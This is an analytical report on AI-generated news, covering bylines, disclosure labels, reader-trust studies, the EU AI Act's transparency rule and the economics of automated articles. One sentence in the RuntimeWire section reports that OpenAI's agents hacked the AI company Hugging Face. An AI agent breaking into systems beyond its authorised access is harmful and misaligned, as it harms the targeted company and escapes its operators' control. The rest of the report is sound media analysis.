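The publisher carries most of the legal responsibility for an article, so a reporter's name matters mainly because the reporter has a reputation to lose. Ars Technica, for example, dismissed its senior AI reporter over the invented quotations. The name in the Quartz byline gives readers less assurance because it had no earlier record in journalism to damage. Quartz also promises oversight by "Quartz journalists" without naming them, so readers don't know whether the reporter in the byline or somebody else approved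 an article.

The byline has no email address. Quartz's About page, in a copy from November 2025, listed contacts for memberships, advertising, licensing, press inquiries and technical bugs, but none for mistakes in articles. Unless Quartz has since added one, a reader who spotted the "X $TWTR-rays" would have had nowhere obvious to report the error.

An openly automated article can do better than this. The Rio Times put no reporter's name on its piece about October's inflation expectations, but at the foot it states that its automated newsroom produced the text, names its publisher and editor-in-chief as the person with editorial responsibility, and links to a form for reporting errors.

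### Names, desks, bots and tags

Some publishers sign AI-written news with the name of a desk. Business Insider's "AI News Desk" makes the use of AI clear, but a reader could have taken the "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom" of 2025 for a team of analysts. Other publishers name the software. Futurism's *The Spanfeller Touch* reports that the car site Jalopnik, which G/O Media also owned, used the byline "Jalopnik Bot" on what appeared to be automated articles until G/O sold the site in February 2025. "Decrypt Agent" also names the software, though "agent" is a vaguer word than "bot".

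CoinDesk, a large cryptocurrency news site, keeps the human author's name and adds a second byline, "AI Boost". According to CoinDesk's explanation, quoted by Press Gazette, the tag means that a text-generating tool contributed to the article, which was in every case "edited, fact-checked and published by a human". This is much more informative than Quartz's practice. Readers can see which articles involved AI and who worked on them, and CoinDesk promises fact-checking, a more specific commitment than oversight. They can't see how much the tool contributed, because the tag could mean two rephrased paragraphs or a complete draft. Cleveland.com similarly pairs a reporter's name with a desk's name, and explains the AI's role in a note at the bottom of the article.

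The Defiant, another cryptocurrency site, almost stopped naming journalists in its bylines in June 2026. By the autumn, it had published 1,493 articles under the byline "The Defiant Team". Press Gazette ran one of them through its detector, which scored it as 100% AI-generated. One article is a tiny sample, and there may well be a team. But such a byline usually means that several people worked on an article together, and readers can't tell whether they did or whether one editor used a language model.

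The worst practice is to invent an author. In 2026, Crypto News began publishing articles by "Andrew Folkler". According to his biography on the site, he had written for Forbes and Bloomberg, but Press Gazette found no articles by him at either and no trace of him elsewhere online except a suspended X account. Press Gazette's detector rated his portrait as AI-generated, and the articles appeared to be as well. A former employee, whose employment Press Gazette verified, said that in about February the company had set up "sock puppet accounts" for people who don't exist and had told staff to edit AI text and publish it under them. No single piece of this evidence is conclusive, but the false credentials and the employee's account together make a strong case that the author is an invention.

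Publishers used invented bylines before language models were good at news. In November 2023, Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews by authors such as "Drew Ortiz", whose portrait was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, blamed a contractor and said the contractor had assured it that people wrote the reviews under pen names. Outlets can also be deceived by freelancers. In August 2025, Business Insider removed two first-person essays by a freelancer called "Margaux Blanchard" after learning that they appeared to be AI-written, according to TheWrap.

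The reporting on Quartz does not show that its byline is invented. Press Gazette wrote that a person appears to be behind it, and found no false credentials or artificial portrait. The byline has no biography or portrait, which is unhelpful to readers but very different from a fabricated career at Forbes.

| Form | Example | Reveals the use of AI | Names a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person's name alone | Quartz in 2026 | no | yes |
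| A desk | Business Insider AI News Desk | yes | no |
| A bot | Jalopnik Bot | yes | no |
| A person and a desk | Cleveland.com | in a note at the foot | yes |
| A person and an AI tag | CoinDesk's AI Boost | yes | yes |
| A team | The Defiant Team | no | no |
| An invented person | "Andrew Folkler" | no | only in appearance |

### Quartz's notice of 2025 and its statement of 2026

Quartz used to label its AI articles. In January 2025, each one had an AI byline, a list of sources and a notice at the bottom warning of possible errors. Aftermath despised the articles but credited Quartz for listing the sources.

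By October 2026, Quartz used a person's byline and a general statement that AI is "central" to how it works. Press Gazette quoted the statement as a disclaimer on Quartz's website but did not say where on the site it appeared or mention labels on individual articles. There is little other evidence on labels. A July 2026 copy of the text of Quartz's feature on 1990s predictions has no AI notice at its beginning or end, but the copy leaves out the headline and byline and may also have left out a label next to them. The MIT Media Lab's extract from the feature has the byline and no notice. Hobson, who looked at Quartz's homepage on October 18, found "few clues" about which articles AI had produced.

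Quartz probably doesn't mark single articles, though opening a dozen of them would test this. If that is right, readers of any one article had more information in January 2025 than in October 2026. The new statement is better in one respect, because it promises that a journalist is involved, while the 2025 notice only warned readers that the text might be wrong. But readers who arrive from a search engine or read a syndicated copy on Yahoo will probably never see that promise.

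*Newsweek* found a compromise between the two. In 2024 almost every article on its site ended with a one-line note linking to a page about how the magazine uses AI, according to Nieman Lab's *Newsweek is making generative AI a fixture in its newsroom* (2024). Readers could find the policy from the article, but because nearly every article carried the same note, they couldn't use it to tell which articles AI had drafted and which were produced without AI.

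Publishers that want more specific AI labels often already have the information. Reach, which owns many British newspapers, expects its journalists to be "very transparent with their line managers" about the tools they use, its chief content officer said in Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis*. Under its *Editorial AI Policy*, the cryptocurrency publisher Blockworks has staff tag AI contributions in internal planning documents and discloses them to readers when they are "material". That threshold is sensible if an editor applies it honestly, since few readers care whether software fixed a comma, but it leaves the publisher to decide what counts as material.

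### What readers want

In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey, roughly half of US adults said that AI would have a negative effect on news over the next 20 years, and 10% expected a positive one, according to TheWrap. In another Pew survey that year, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text. About half had little or no confidence that they could.

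The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, studied a question closer to the Quartz case for its *Generative AI and News Report 2025*. It asked people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States how comfortable they were with news made in different ways.

| How the news is made | Share who are comfortable |
| --- | --- |
| entirely by a human journalist | 62% |
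| mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| entirely by AI | 12% |

Quartz's description of its own work could fit either of the two middle rows, which are 22 percentage points apart. If Press Gazette's description is accurate, the articles belong in the lower one. Human oversight reassures some people, but only nine points separate AI news with oversight from AI news without it, perhaps because many people doubt that the oversight happens. In the same survey, only a third of respondents thought that journalists always or often check what AI produces before publishing it.

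In 2024, Trusting News, an American project that helps newsrooms earn trust, worked with ten newsrooms to survey more than 6,000 people, and about 94% wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. The respondents already followed those newsrooms and chose to answer, so the figure for the general public is probably lower. But it would have to be much lower to change the conclusion that readers strongly favour disclosure.

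### What labels do to trust

Readers ask for AI labels, but in experiments these labels tend to make them trust the news less. Toff and Simon showed 1,483 Americans real AI-generated news articles, labeled for only some of the participants (*"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, 2025). People who saw the label rated the news organization about half a point lower on an 11-point trust scale, but they did not rate the articles themselves as less accurate or less fair. The drop was concentrated among people who trusted the news more to begin with and knew more about how journalism works, presumably the readers a business publication most wants.

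Toff and Simon also found that most of the loss of trust disappeared when the label came with a list of the sources used to generate the article. Quartz's articles of January 2025 had both a label and a list of sources, so they were close in form to the version that did best. The problem was that some of the lists led to other AI-generated text.

Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain for *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024). Participants rated headlines with that label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a human had written them. The effect was modest, about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Altay and Gilardi then gave some participants a definition of the label and found that the others assumed AI had done everything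 without human supervision. A publisher that has an editor check its AI drafts but labels them only "AI-generated" therefore leads readers to underestimate the human work involved.

In a Swiss experiment by Gilardi and colleagues (2024), 599 people read excerpts from articles by journalists, by journalists with AI help, or by AI alone, and rated their quality about equally. After learning how the articles were made, those who had read the AI versions were more willing than the others to continue reading, perhaps out of curiosity, but they were no more willing to read AI-generated news in the future.

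It is consistent to want labels and to trust labelled articles less, just as shoppers often ask for ingredient lists in order to avoid certain ingredients. Some loss of trust was justified, at least in 2025. When Russell and colleagues fact-checked articles, they found false or invented claims far more often in those flagged as AI-generated, so readers who knew which articles those were would have been right to be warier of them. Less distrust should be justified for articles written with the models of late 2026. Participants also doubted true headlines, which is a more serious problem because a label does some harm if it makes people disbelieve correct unemployment figures.

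Publishers have an incentive not to label AI-assisted articles, because labels slightly reduce readers' trust. A competitor that uses the same software without labels avoids that loss, at least until somebody runs a detector. As one would expect, disclosure was rare in the newspaper audit.

Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments about work such as grading students and applying for jobs. People who disclosed their use of AI lost trust, but they lost more when somebody else exposed it. If news readers react the same way, a publisher deciding whether to disclose its use of AI should consider how likely exposure is. A site that publishes 52 articles a day under one name is likely to be exposed, because the trade press uses detectors as accurate as Pangram.

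### The argument over disclosure

The strongest recent defence of not disclosing AI use came from *The Wall Street Journal*. On August 24, 2026, its opinion section published an essay by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's leadership. Readers noticed phrases typical of chatbots and posted results from Pangram's AI detector. Druckenmiller readily confirmed that he had used AI, compared it to using a calculator for math, and saw no reason it should matter. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message." Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*, reported that the section's editor, Paul Gigot, agreed. Gigot called AI a "fact of modern life" and considered the essay acceptable without a disclosure because it expressed Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion".

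For an opinion piece, this is a reasonable position. Readers wanted to know what Druckenmiller thought about Bessent, and the essay's central claim was true if he sincerely agreed with it. Politicians have long put their names to speeches written by other people. But readers also use prose to judge how carefully someone has thought, and it is much weaker evidence of that when a model writes it.

The argument is much weaker for news. Endorsing an unemployment figure doesn't make it correct. A news byline implies that somebody found something out or at least checked it, and whether they did is a matter of fact. The calculator comparison also fails here, because AI can invent quotations and calculators don't. It has some force for the most routine articles. If Quartz correctly reports a company's quarterly sales from the company's own release, few readers are worse off for not knowing what wrote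 it.

Other publications ban AI-written prose. The science magazine Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* bars text that AI has generated or line-edited, including in pitches and newsletters, unless the AI's output is the subject of the story. Staff may use AI for light copy-editing, and contributors may use it for brainstorming and as a research aid. Ars Technica has a similar ban. Such a rule is easy for readers to understand and means the publication doesn't have to label anything, but it did not keep the invented quotations out of Ars Technica.

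A label would be most useful if it described who did what. Quartz could print a line such as "AI wrote this article from an Associated Press report, and an editor checked the figures against it." That would correct the assumption that Altay and Gilardi identified and name the source, which helped in Toff and Simon's experiment. Much of the line's value is that it would be awkward to print if nobody had checked the figures.

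### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required organizations to disclose when they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) calls this the law's most consequential change for journalism. The requirement's effect on news sites depends on a broad exception, under which text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

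Two weeks before the start date, the European Commission explained its interpretation of these terms in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but regulators will probably follow them.

Public interest covers politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic or financial development that people might reasonably debate. In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to Quartz's business, a newspaper that publishes an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision must label the summary unless somebody has reviewed it.

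The standard for review is stricter than many publishers may have expected. One or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text, and checking facts is the minimum. Editorial control means that someone responsible, such as an editor-in-chief, actually exercises the power to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, including whether its sources are trustworthy. The Commission lists several things that don't qualify:

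- spell-checking and other purely formal checks
- the mere existence of an editorial policy
- review by another AI system
- quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content

If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

The publisher must also state publicly, in a place that is easy to find, who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. A website's terms and conditions are sufficient for this information but not for the AI label, which readers must be able to notice by the time they first see the text. The Commission's example is a label at the start of the text. National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that vague labels and general references in website footers are unlikely to suffice.

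Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). They don't need to label text they published before August 2. The rule covers anything published since then, even if a model wrote it earlier.

### How the rule applies to Quartz

The European Commission considers that the duty covers an organization outside the EU if it uses AI and foresees that people in the EU will see the results. The Commission treats posting on the globally accessible internet as one way of directing material to the EU. It exempts material that reaches people there through channels the organization could neither foresee nor control. Quartz publishes international business news on an open website, so the duty very probably applies to it unless it blocks European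 visitors.

The duty would fall on the company. An employee who works under a publisher's instructions is not separately responsible, and the publisher remains responsible when it uses freelancers. The reporter named in the byline would therefore not normally be in breach, whatever readers infer from it.

Most of the subjects would also count as matters of public interest. The New York Fed's inflation survey, which Quartz covered in one of the articles that Press Gazette tested, is plainly an economic matter of public interest. An article on the best dog breeds for children probably isn't, although a passage on which breeds bite might count as consumer safety. Quartz's general statement is not a label on the article, and by the Commission's standard, having a policy does not prove that anyone reviewed a particular text. Quartz needs either to label its AI-written articles or, to qualify for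 the exception, to be able to show that a knowledgeable person checked the facts in each one. Checking 52 articles would take at least most of a working day.

Press Gazette's report doesn't establish a breach. If an editor really checks every article, Quartz may legally publish them all in Europe without a label. Approving headlines or reading for typos would not be enough. Automatically inserting stock symbols after an editor approves an article probably wouldn't cancel the exception, since adding "$DIS" to a company's name is hardly a substantive change, and simple software can do it without AI.

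Copies of Quartz's articles appear on other sites, and Muck Rack lists articles under the byline in several languages. If AI translated them, the Commission's examples suggest that a person would have to review the translations too. A publisher that uses labels should take reasonable steps to make them appear wherever its articles do, for example through its contracts with distributors. A site that only republishes the articles has no such duty, although the Commission encourages it to keep any marking.

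Because of the exception, an unlabelled article on a law-abiding European site may have been written by a reporter, or by a language model whose draft an editor has checked. The EU treats the label mainly as a warning that nobody has taken proper responsibility for a text, while the readers in the surveys also want to know how it was made. The lawmakers' choice is defensible, because an accurate, checked article does little harm whoever wrote it, and publishers have a reason to pay for checking. But the exception won't give readers the disclosure most of them say they want.

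### New York's bill

A New York bill would come closer to that. State senator Patricia Fahy and assembly member Nily Rozic introduced the NY FAIR News Act in early 2026. In its original form, it would require news organizations to label material that generative AI had substantially composed and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. The EU rule lets a publisher avoid the label by doing the review, but this version of the bill would require both.

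The bill would face a constitutional challenge if it became law, since American courts are suspicious of laws that dictate what publishers print. Whether it could apply to Quartz would also depend on where the site now operates. Quartz's About page in November 2025 listed a headquarters on the Avenue of the Americas in New York City, but parts of the page dated from the previous owner, and Redbrick is Canadian.

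## Whether cheap AI articles can pay for original journalism

Under both the EU's exception and the New York bill, a publisher has to pay somebody to check AI-written news. Whether a site can afford that depends on what the articles earn. Earnings matter even more to Quartz's apparent strategy. Hobson sees it as two kinds of publishing under one name, with cheap articles on the website and original journalism in the newsletters and a podcast.

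There is a good case for this strategy, though Quartz has not made it in public. The strategy works only if four premises are true. First, with AI, one person can produce a website's daily news for very little money. Second, the articles bring in readers, or income from sites that republish them. Third, the publisher puts the money or time it saves into original reporting. Fourth, readers keep trusting the name, so the original reporting keeps its value. So far, Quartz's record clearly supports only the premise about output.

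### How much one person can produce

The best-known example is Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the American business magazine *Fortune*, who published about 600 stories in six months with the help of AI, or nearly five per weekday. According to Futurism, that total is more than Lichtenberg's colleagues write in a year.

Lichtenberg described the work to Simon and Adami in *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*. A story often starts from a press release, an investment bank's research note or a survey by a firm such as Gallup. AI gathers quotations and statistics or summarizes the document, and Lichtenberg then checks the numbers and quotations against the originals. *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief has said that most of the stories are at least half Lichtenberg's own work. Futurism describes the process more harshly, saying that Lichtenberg pastes press releases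 into a chatbot and asks for an article. Both descriptions could be true of different stories. AI doesn't fully explain the speed, since Lichtenberg was editing dozens of stories a day before it existed.

Newsquest, a British publisher of local newspapers, uses "AI-assisted reporter" as a job title. It employed seven at the end of 2023 and later 36, according to Maher's *Newsquest now employing 36 'AI-assisted reporters'*. The reporter enters a press release or notes into a language model, which writes a story, and then checks the facts and quotations. Most of the resulting articles are AI-generated, despite the job title. AOP's *The AI-Assisted Reporter*, an award entry, reports that a team of more than 30 produces 9,000 stories a month, which is up to 300 each, or about 14 per working day.

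At Cleveland.com, the website of the *Plain Dealer*, reporters type up their notes and quotations and send them to a "rewrite desk". An editor there uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to draft the article, checks the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final review. The Spokesman-Review reports that the *Plain Dealer* expects the reporters who cover three suburban counties to file four stories a day this way. But Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, said that reporters produce the same number of stories per week as before and have a day left over, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). The two statements may refer to different reporters, or one may describe a quota and the other what reporters file. If a week's stories now take four days instead of five, output per day has risen by 25%, a modest gain next to Quartz's.

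Business Insider and the Belgian publisher Mediahuis have not published output figures. Business Insider's AI desk began as a month-long pilot around the end of 2025. According to TheWrap, a model writes short items such as obituaries of chief executives, and human editors oversee the results.

Mediahuis has about 25 titles in five countries and wants to automate what it calls "first-line" news. Its experiment uses a chain of AI agents, each with one job, as described by Tobitt, in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*:

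1. A database collects material from parliaments, news agencies, companies and politicians' social media accounts.
2. Commissioning agents decide which items suit each title's readers.
3. Other agents write the story, find pictures and check the law and the facts.
4. A monitoring agent follows public discussion of the subject. If opinions diverge sharply, it sends an editor an outline for an original article.
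5. A person reviews each finished story and publishes it.

Some newsrooms have been built entirely around AI from the beginning. Kahn cites a database that lists about 30 of them worldwide. RuntimeWire, an American technology site that Ryan Merket founded in May 2026, is the most like Quartz because all its articles carry a single byline, which is Merket's own. Merket says openly that an AI system writes the articles and that the founder is responsible for fixing any errors. RuntimeWire had published nearly 2,000 articles, many without any human intervention, when Forward Future's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* came out.

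Redazione Zero, in Italy, has no human in its daily process. Every morning, one agent running on an Anthropic model and another on an OpenAI model gather news independently. Automated checks filter what they find, and the system chooses and writes its stories under a published charter. Separate AI verifiers can block a story before publication. Emilio Salmeri, the publisher, sets the rules but doesn't choose or read the stories in advance. To limit the damage from mistakes, the charter bans crime and court reporting and medical advice.

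| Newsroom | Published figure | Approximate daily rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Fortune*, one editor | 600 stories in six months | nearly 5 per weekday |
| Cleveland.com, county reporters | 4 stories a day expected | 4 each |
| Newsquest, AI-assisted reporters | 9,000 stories a month from more than 30 people | up to 14 each per working day |
| RuntimeWire, one founder | nearly 2,000 articles since May 2026 | 10 to 30, depending on the date of the count |
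| Quartz, one byline | at least 52 articles on October 8, 2026 | 52 on that day |

Quartz's total for October 8 is about eleven times Lichtenberg's rate and nearly four times Newsquest's. Its average since March may have been as low as 21 a day, but even that would be well above both rates. So AI almost certainly lets one person publish many more articles.

Article counts are a poor measure of productivity because a rewritten press release counts as much as a month's investigation. Christian Broughton, chief executive of *The Independent*, offered a broader measure when he told a Press Gazette event that editors who make full use of its AI tools are "six times more economically productive" than those who don't. Broughton apparently didn't define the term, which could refer to revenue, page views or articles per editor. The editors who took up the tools may also have already been the fastest,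 or may cover subjects that attract more advertising. A fair test would give the tools to some editors at random and compare their results with everyone else's.

No newsroom in the table has published a test like that. Newsquest's number comes from an award entry and Cleveland.com's from its own editors, so both sources had a reason to present the work favourably, though the numbers could easily be accurate. The counts for Quartz and Decrypt are better evidence of output because outsiders made them, but they don't measure how long anyone worked.

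### What an article costs

Publishers seldom disclose what they spend on language models, so this estimate assumes prices that are probably high, at $10 per million tokens a model reads and $50 per million it writes. A token is a word or part of one, and a 385-word article is about 510 tokens. For a simple rewrite, the model might read 3,000 tokens of source text and instructions and write 600, which would cost about 6 cents. A chain of agents with several drafts and checks might read 60,000 tokens and write 8,000, for about $1.

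People cost more than AI. At an assumed $30 an hour, including the employer's costs, an eight-hour day costs $240. The cost per article in the table is that amount divided by the number of articles, plus $1 for AI where the newsroom uses it.

| Articles per person per day | Example | Cost of each article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Quartz in 2015 | $240 |
| 4 | Cleveland.com's county reporters | $61 |
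| 14 | Newsquest | $18 |
| 52 | Quartz on October 8, 2026 | $5.60 |

Even at 52 articles a day, labour is more than four fifths of the cost, so a cheaper model would save very little. If a second person spent 18 minutes independently verifying each article, that would add $9 and more than double the cost, to nearly $15. That is still about a sixteenth of what an article cost in 2015.

The products aren't equivalent, because Quartz's reporters in 2015 looked for angles that other sites had missed. Running costs can also leave out a lot of work. Merket works 14 to 16 hours a day on RuntimeWire, according to Forward Future, and doesn't count that labour as an expense. But even with somewhat different assumptions, AI articles are cheap enough that a publisher could pay for real checking and still spend much less than before.

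### Whether the articles bring readers

The best figure in favour comes from *Fortune*, where AI-assisted articles drew nearly 20% of web traffic in the second half of 2025. That is a lot for a small project, but without knowing what share of *Fortune*'s articles they were, one can't say whether they drew more or fewer readers per article than the rest. Some of those readers would presumably have read another *Fortune* article instead. When Simon and Adami asked Lichtenberg whether the stories bring in subscribers, he didn't want to reveal much about the business but said the approach had been "working for me and for us".

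Cleveland.com has a tool that turns its reporters' podcasts into written stories. Its editor, Chris Quinn, says these stories drew more than 10 million page views in 2025. He also says AI is improving the company's finances, but gives no numbers. Because the stories start from the newsroom's own material, their traffic is not good evidence about rewrites of other outlets' news.

Quartz's own traffic has fallen. The analytics company Similarweb estimated 2.8 million visits in March 2025, according to Tobitt, and about 1.8 million "visitors" in September 2026, according to Press Gazette. If "visitors" literally means individual people, the decline in visits would be smaller than these figures suggest, because one person can visit several times.

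Both figures almost certainly count visits, though. Tobitt reported that the March 2025 figure was 85% below the March 2020 one, which puts March 2020 at nearly 19 million visits. Press Gazette described its 1.8 million as around a tenth of Quartz's traffic in 2020, which is right only if both numbers are visits. The table's figures for earlier years are calculated from Tobitt's percentages.

| Month | Estimated visits to Quartz |
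| --- | --- |
| March 2020 | 18.7 million |
| March 2022 | 6.8 million |
| March 2023 | 3.5 million |
| March 2024 | 4.1 million |
| March 2025 | 2.8 million |
| September 2026 | about 1.8 million |

Most of the decline in visits happened long before the AI-assisted reporter's byline appeared. From March 2025 to September 2026, visits fell at an annual rate of about 25%, slightly slower than the 32% of the year before. There is no published figure for early 2026, when the byline began, so the data don't show whether AI slowed the decline. Thousands of additional articles have not brought Quartz's traffic back to its level in early 2025, let alone 2020.

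Jim Spanfeller, chief executive of the previous owner, G/O Media, claimed a 300% increase in page views over ten months under the company, while Similarweb recorded the 32% fall in visits over a year. A visit includes all the pages someone opens until they have been inactive for half an hour, so a publisher can increase page views by getting each visitor to open more pages. Slideshows such as "The 5 best cities in America for single men" can do this if each slide loads a new page. If both figures are right and cover roughly the same period, pages per visit rose nearly sixfold. Some of the difference between the figures may come from how the two companies count.

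Advertisers who pay each time an ad loads care more about page views than visits. Visits are the better measure for a publisher trying to win new newsletter readers, because one person who views ten slides is still only one potential subscriber.

### Fewer links from Google

Other publishers are losing readers too. Google's AI Overviews now appear on 90% of searches associated with articles from People Inc., a large American magazine publisher. Its traffic from Google search has dropped by 70% in two years, according to AdExchanger's *With Search Traffic Down 70%, People Inc. Bets On Revenue*. Total visits to its main sites were down 26% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Quartz's annual rate of decline. Social platforms are also sending fewer readers. Tobitt reported that Quartz had 267,900 visits from social media in March 2025, 43% fewer than a year earlier and about a tenth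 of its total.

Google's summaries are bad for any news site but worst for one that mostly rewrites, because a reader who wants the latest inflation figure can get it from the summary without opening Quartz. Many publishers have drawn that conclusion. In the survey for the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026*, the share planning to do more original investigations and on-the-ground reporting exceeded the share planning to do less by 91 percentage points. For general news, the share planning to do less was 38 points higher.

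Google could also reduce Quartz's traffic deliberately. In March 2024 it added a rule against "scaled content abuse" to its spam policies. The rule covers sites that publish large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, with little value for users, whether people or software wrote them. Neither using AI nor publishing 52 articles in a day breaks the rule in itself, so Google would have to judge whether the articles help readers. An accurate summary of a government release probably helps a little, but it adds almost nothing if dozens of near-identical summaries are already online.

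There is no public evidence that Google has penalized Quartz. The cryptocurrency site CoinTelegraph shows how much traffic a site might lose from such a penalty. According to Press Gazette, it claimed up to 23 million page views a month in 2023, its visibility on Google fell dramatically in October 2025, and Similarweb estimated 1.3 million page views for October 2026. But Press Gazette called a penalty only a possible explanation, and CoinTelegraph had also added a gambling section of the kind Google dislikes. The two traffic figures are also not directly comparable, because the first is the publisher's claim and the second is an outside estimate.

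### How much income is plausible

Advertising provided most of Quartz's revenue in 2025, with a "meaningful" amount from memberships. Redbrick has published no accounts for Quartz, so its current income is unknown, but a simple calculation gives a sense of scale. If the site has *V* thousand visits a month and earns *r* dollars in advertising from each thousand, and if it publishes *N* articles that cost *c* dollars each, then

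monthly surplus = *V* × *r* − *N* × *c*

The table assumes 1.8 million visits and 42 articles a day, or 1,260 a month. It shows how many reporters the surplus would fund at $240 a day for 21 days, or about $5,000 a month each. The values of *r* are guesses.

| Advertising income per thousand visits | Reporters it could pay for, at $5.60 an article | Reporters, with full verification at $14.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
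| $5 | less than half of one | none, the site loses money |
| $15 | 4 | nearly 2 |
| $30 | 9 | 7 |

This calculation overstates Quartz's surplus because it credits every visit to the new articles, although some readers come for older ones, and leaves out the cost of editors, ad sales and running the website. Even so, the surplus could pay for only a podcast or a few reporters, not anything close to the 50 journalists Quartz employed in 2022. The right-hand column shows that verification would use up about half of the surplus in the middle row, so a publisher might be tempted to skip it.

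Syndication could change the result. Muck Rack lists many copies of Quartz's articles on Yahoo and MSN, and Similarweb's estimate for Quartz doesn't count people who read them there. Such portals generally pay publishers a fee or a share of advertising income, so one cheap article can earn money in several places. People Inc. increased its licensing revenue by 49% in the third quarter of 2026, mostly through deals with AI companies and with aggregators such as Yahoo and Apple News. Those sites were paying for well-known magazines, and they may pay much less for rewritten business news. Quartz's terms are not public. If they are good, the website's falling traffic matters much less than it seems to, and syndication income may well be why Quartz publishes so many articles.

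The articles might also pay for themselves indirectly, by bringing in newsletter subscribers. A reader who arrives for a story about mortgage rates and signs up may then see advertising every morning for years. That would fit Redbrick's plan to earn more from Quartz's mailing list, but nobody has published how many people subscribe this way.

### Freeing reporters and funding them

Automation can support original journalism by freeing reporters from rewriting press releases or by earning money to pay for new reporters. Most newsrooms promise the first. Quartz had lost almost all its reporters eleven months before the new byline appeared, so it had few left to free, and its AI articles would have to earn the money for original reporting.

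Quartz appears to have original work to fund, both in its newsletters and in *Power Play*, a six-part investigative podcast about the strain AI puts on America's electricity grid. Its editor-in-chief also advertised three jobs in 2026, including the reporting job that would not involve daily news. A publisher interested only in cheap articles would have little reason to do any of this.

None of this shows where the money for the podcast came from. It could have come from advertising in the newsletters, a sponsor or Redbrick's other businesses, and the website might make a loss. Separate accounts for the website and the newsletters would answer the question.

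There is better evidence that AI can free up existing reporters. At Cleveland.com, Atassi gave the example of Hannah Drown, who covered the state of Ohio's quiet purchases of farmland for industry. Because the rewrite desk did the writing, Drown had time to sit with families at their kitchen tables and ask what the land meant to them. Newsquest's chief executive gave a similar example from Hexham, in northern England, where someone cut down the famous Sycamore Gap tree in September 2023. The AI-assisted reporter filled most of the local paper for a week while a colleague investigated, according to Maher in *How Newsquest and its seven AI-assisted reporters are using ChatGPT*.

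These are anecdotes from managers, and others in the same newsrooms are less happy. Four current and former *Plain Dealer* journalists told The Spokesman-Review that the reliance on AI had hurt quality and morale. One feared the paper was becoming a "content farm". Toby Granville, Newsquest's editorial development director, said the company also uses AI-assisted reporters because its newspapers carry so few adverts that they have "a lot more space to fill". Granville said the annual fall in newspaper sales had slowed from about 16% to 10%, but credited better front pages and more local stories, so AI's contribution is unclear.

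Before Cleveland.com set up its rewrite desk, it gave reporters AI tools that searched for story leads and helped with first drafts. The tools turned up more stories than expected, and reporters spent more time typing than ever. According to CJR, Quinn has insisted from the start that the rewrite desk is meant to produce more reporting, not more articles. The saved day remains free for reporting because an editor chose not to fill it with more articles, as a publisher that judges its staff by the number of articles would probably have done straight away.

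Lichtenberg also reports doing more original work since starting to use AI, because AI can only draw on what already exists and readers want something new. Mediahuis hopes to free up much of its 2,000 journalists' time. Its head of AI strategy called the early results "very encouraging" but gave no figures. *The Independent* says that automating tags and search data helped free resources for a podcast investigation of the SAS, Britain's special forces. That saving is believable, but it comes from automating routine tasks rather than from having AI write more articles.

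The argument assumes that AI does the rewriting and people do the reporting, which is only partly true at RuntimeWire. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Merket noticed in a live transcript of a presentation that OpenAI's agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Merket gave the transcript to the AI system, which compared it with official documents and records of earlier incidents. The first version of the story appeared about six minutes later, three hours before *Wired*'s. RuntimeWire also examined the code of Anthropic's desktop application and found signs of an unannounced project. That second story is clearly original reporting. If such work becomes common, a publisher could have AI look for new information instead of using AI rewrites to subsidize people who do. A person would still have to conduct interviews and visit people at home, at least for now.

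### Newsrooms that cut jobs

Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, is the clearest case of savings that did not go to reporters. It laid off most of its editorial team in July 2026, four months after the "Decrypt Agent" byline first appeared. Many cryptocurrency sites were cutting staff at the time, so Decrypt might have dismissed the journalists anyway. By October 20 the bot had published 625 articles, about three a day. Andrey Sergeenkov counted the site's articles and found that its total output had hardly changed after the layoffs. He cautiously concluded that AI helped Decrypt keep up its pace.

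Business Insider cut 21% of its staff, at least 100 people, in May 2025. Ponsford (2025), in *Why Business Insider is axing 100-plus staff and who is leaving*, attributed the cuts to falling advertising revenue and a move away from chasing traffic toward paying subscribers. Staff connected them to AI because the chief executive at the time wrote in the note announcing the cuts that the company was going "all in on AI", but the cuts came months before the AI News Desk existed. Some of those who left were senior investigative journalists, so the company was not simply protecting its original reporting.

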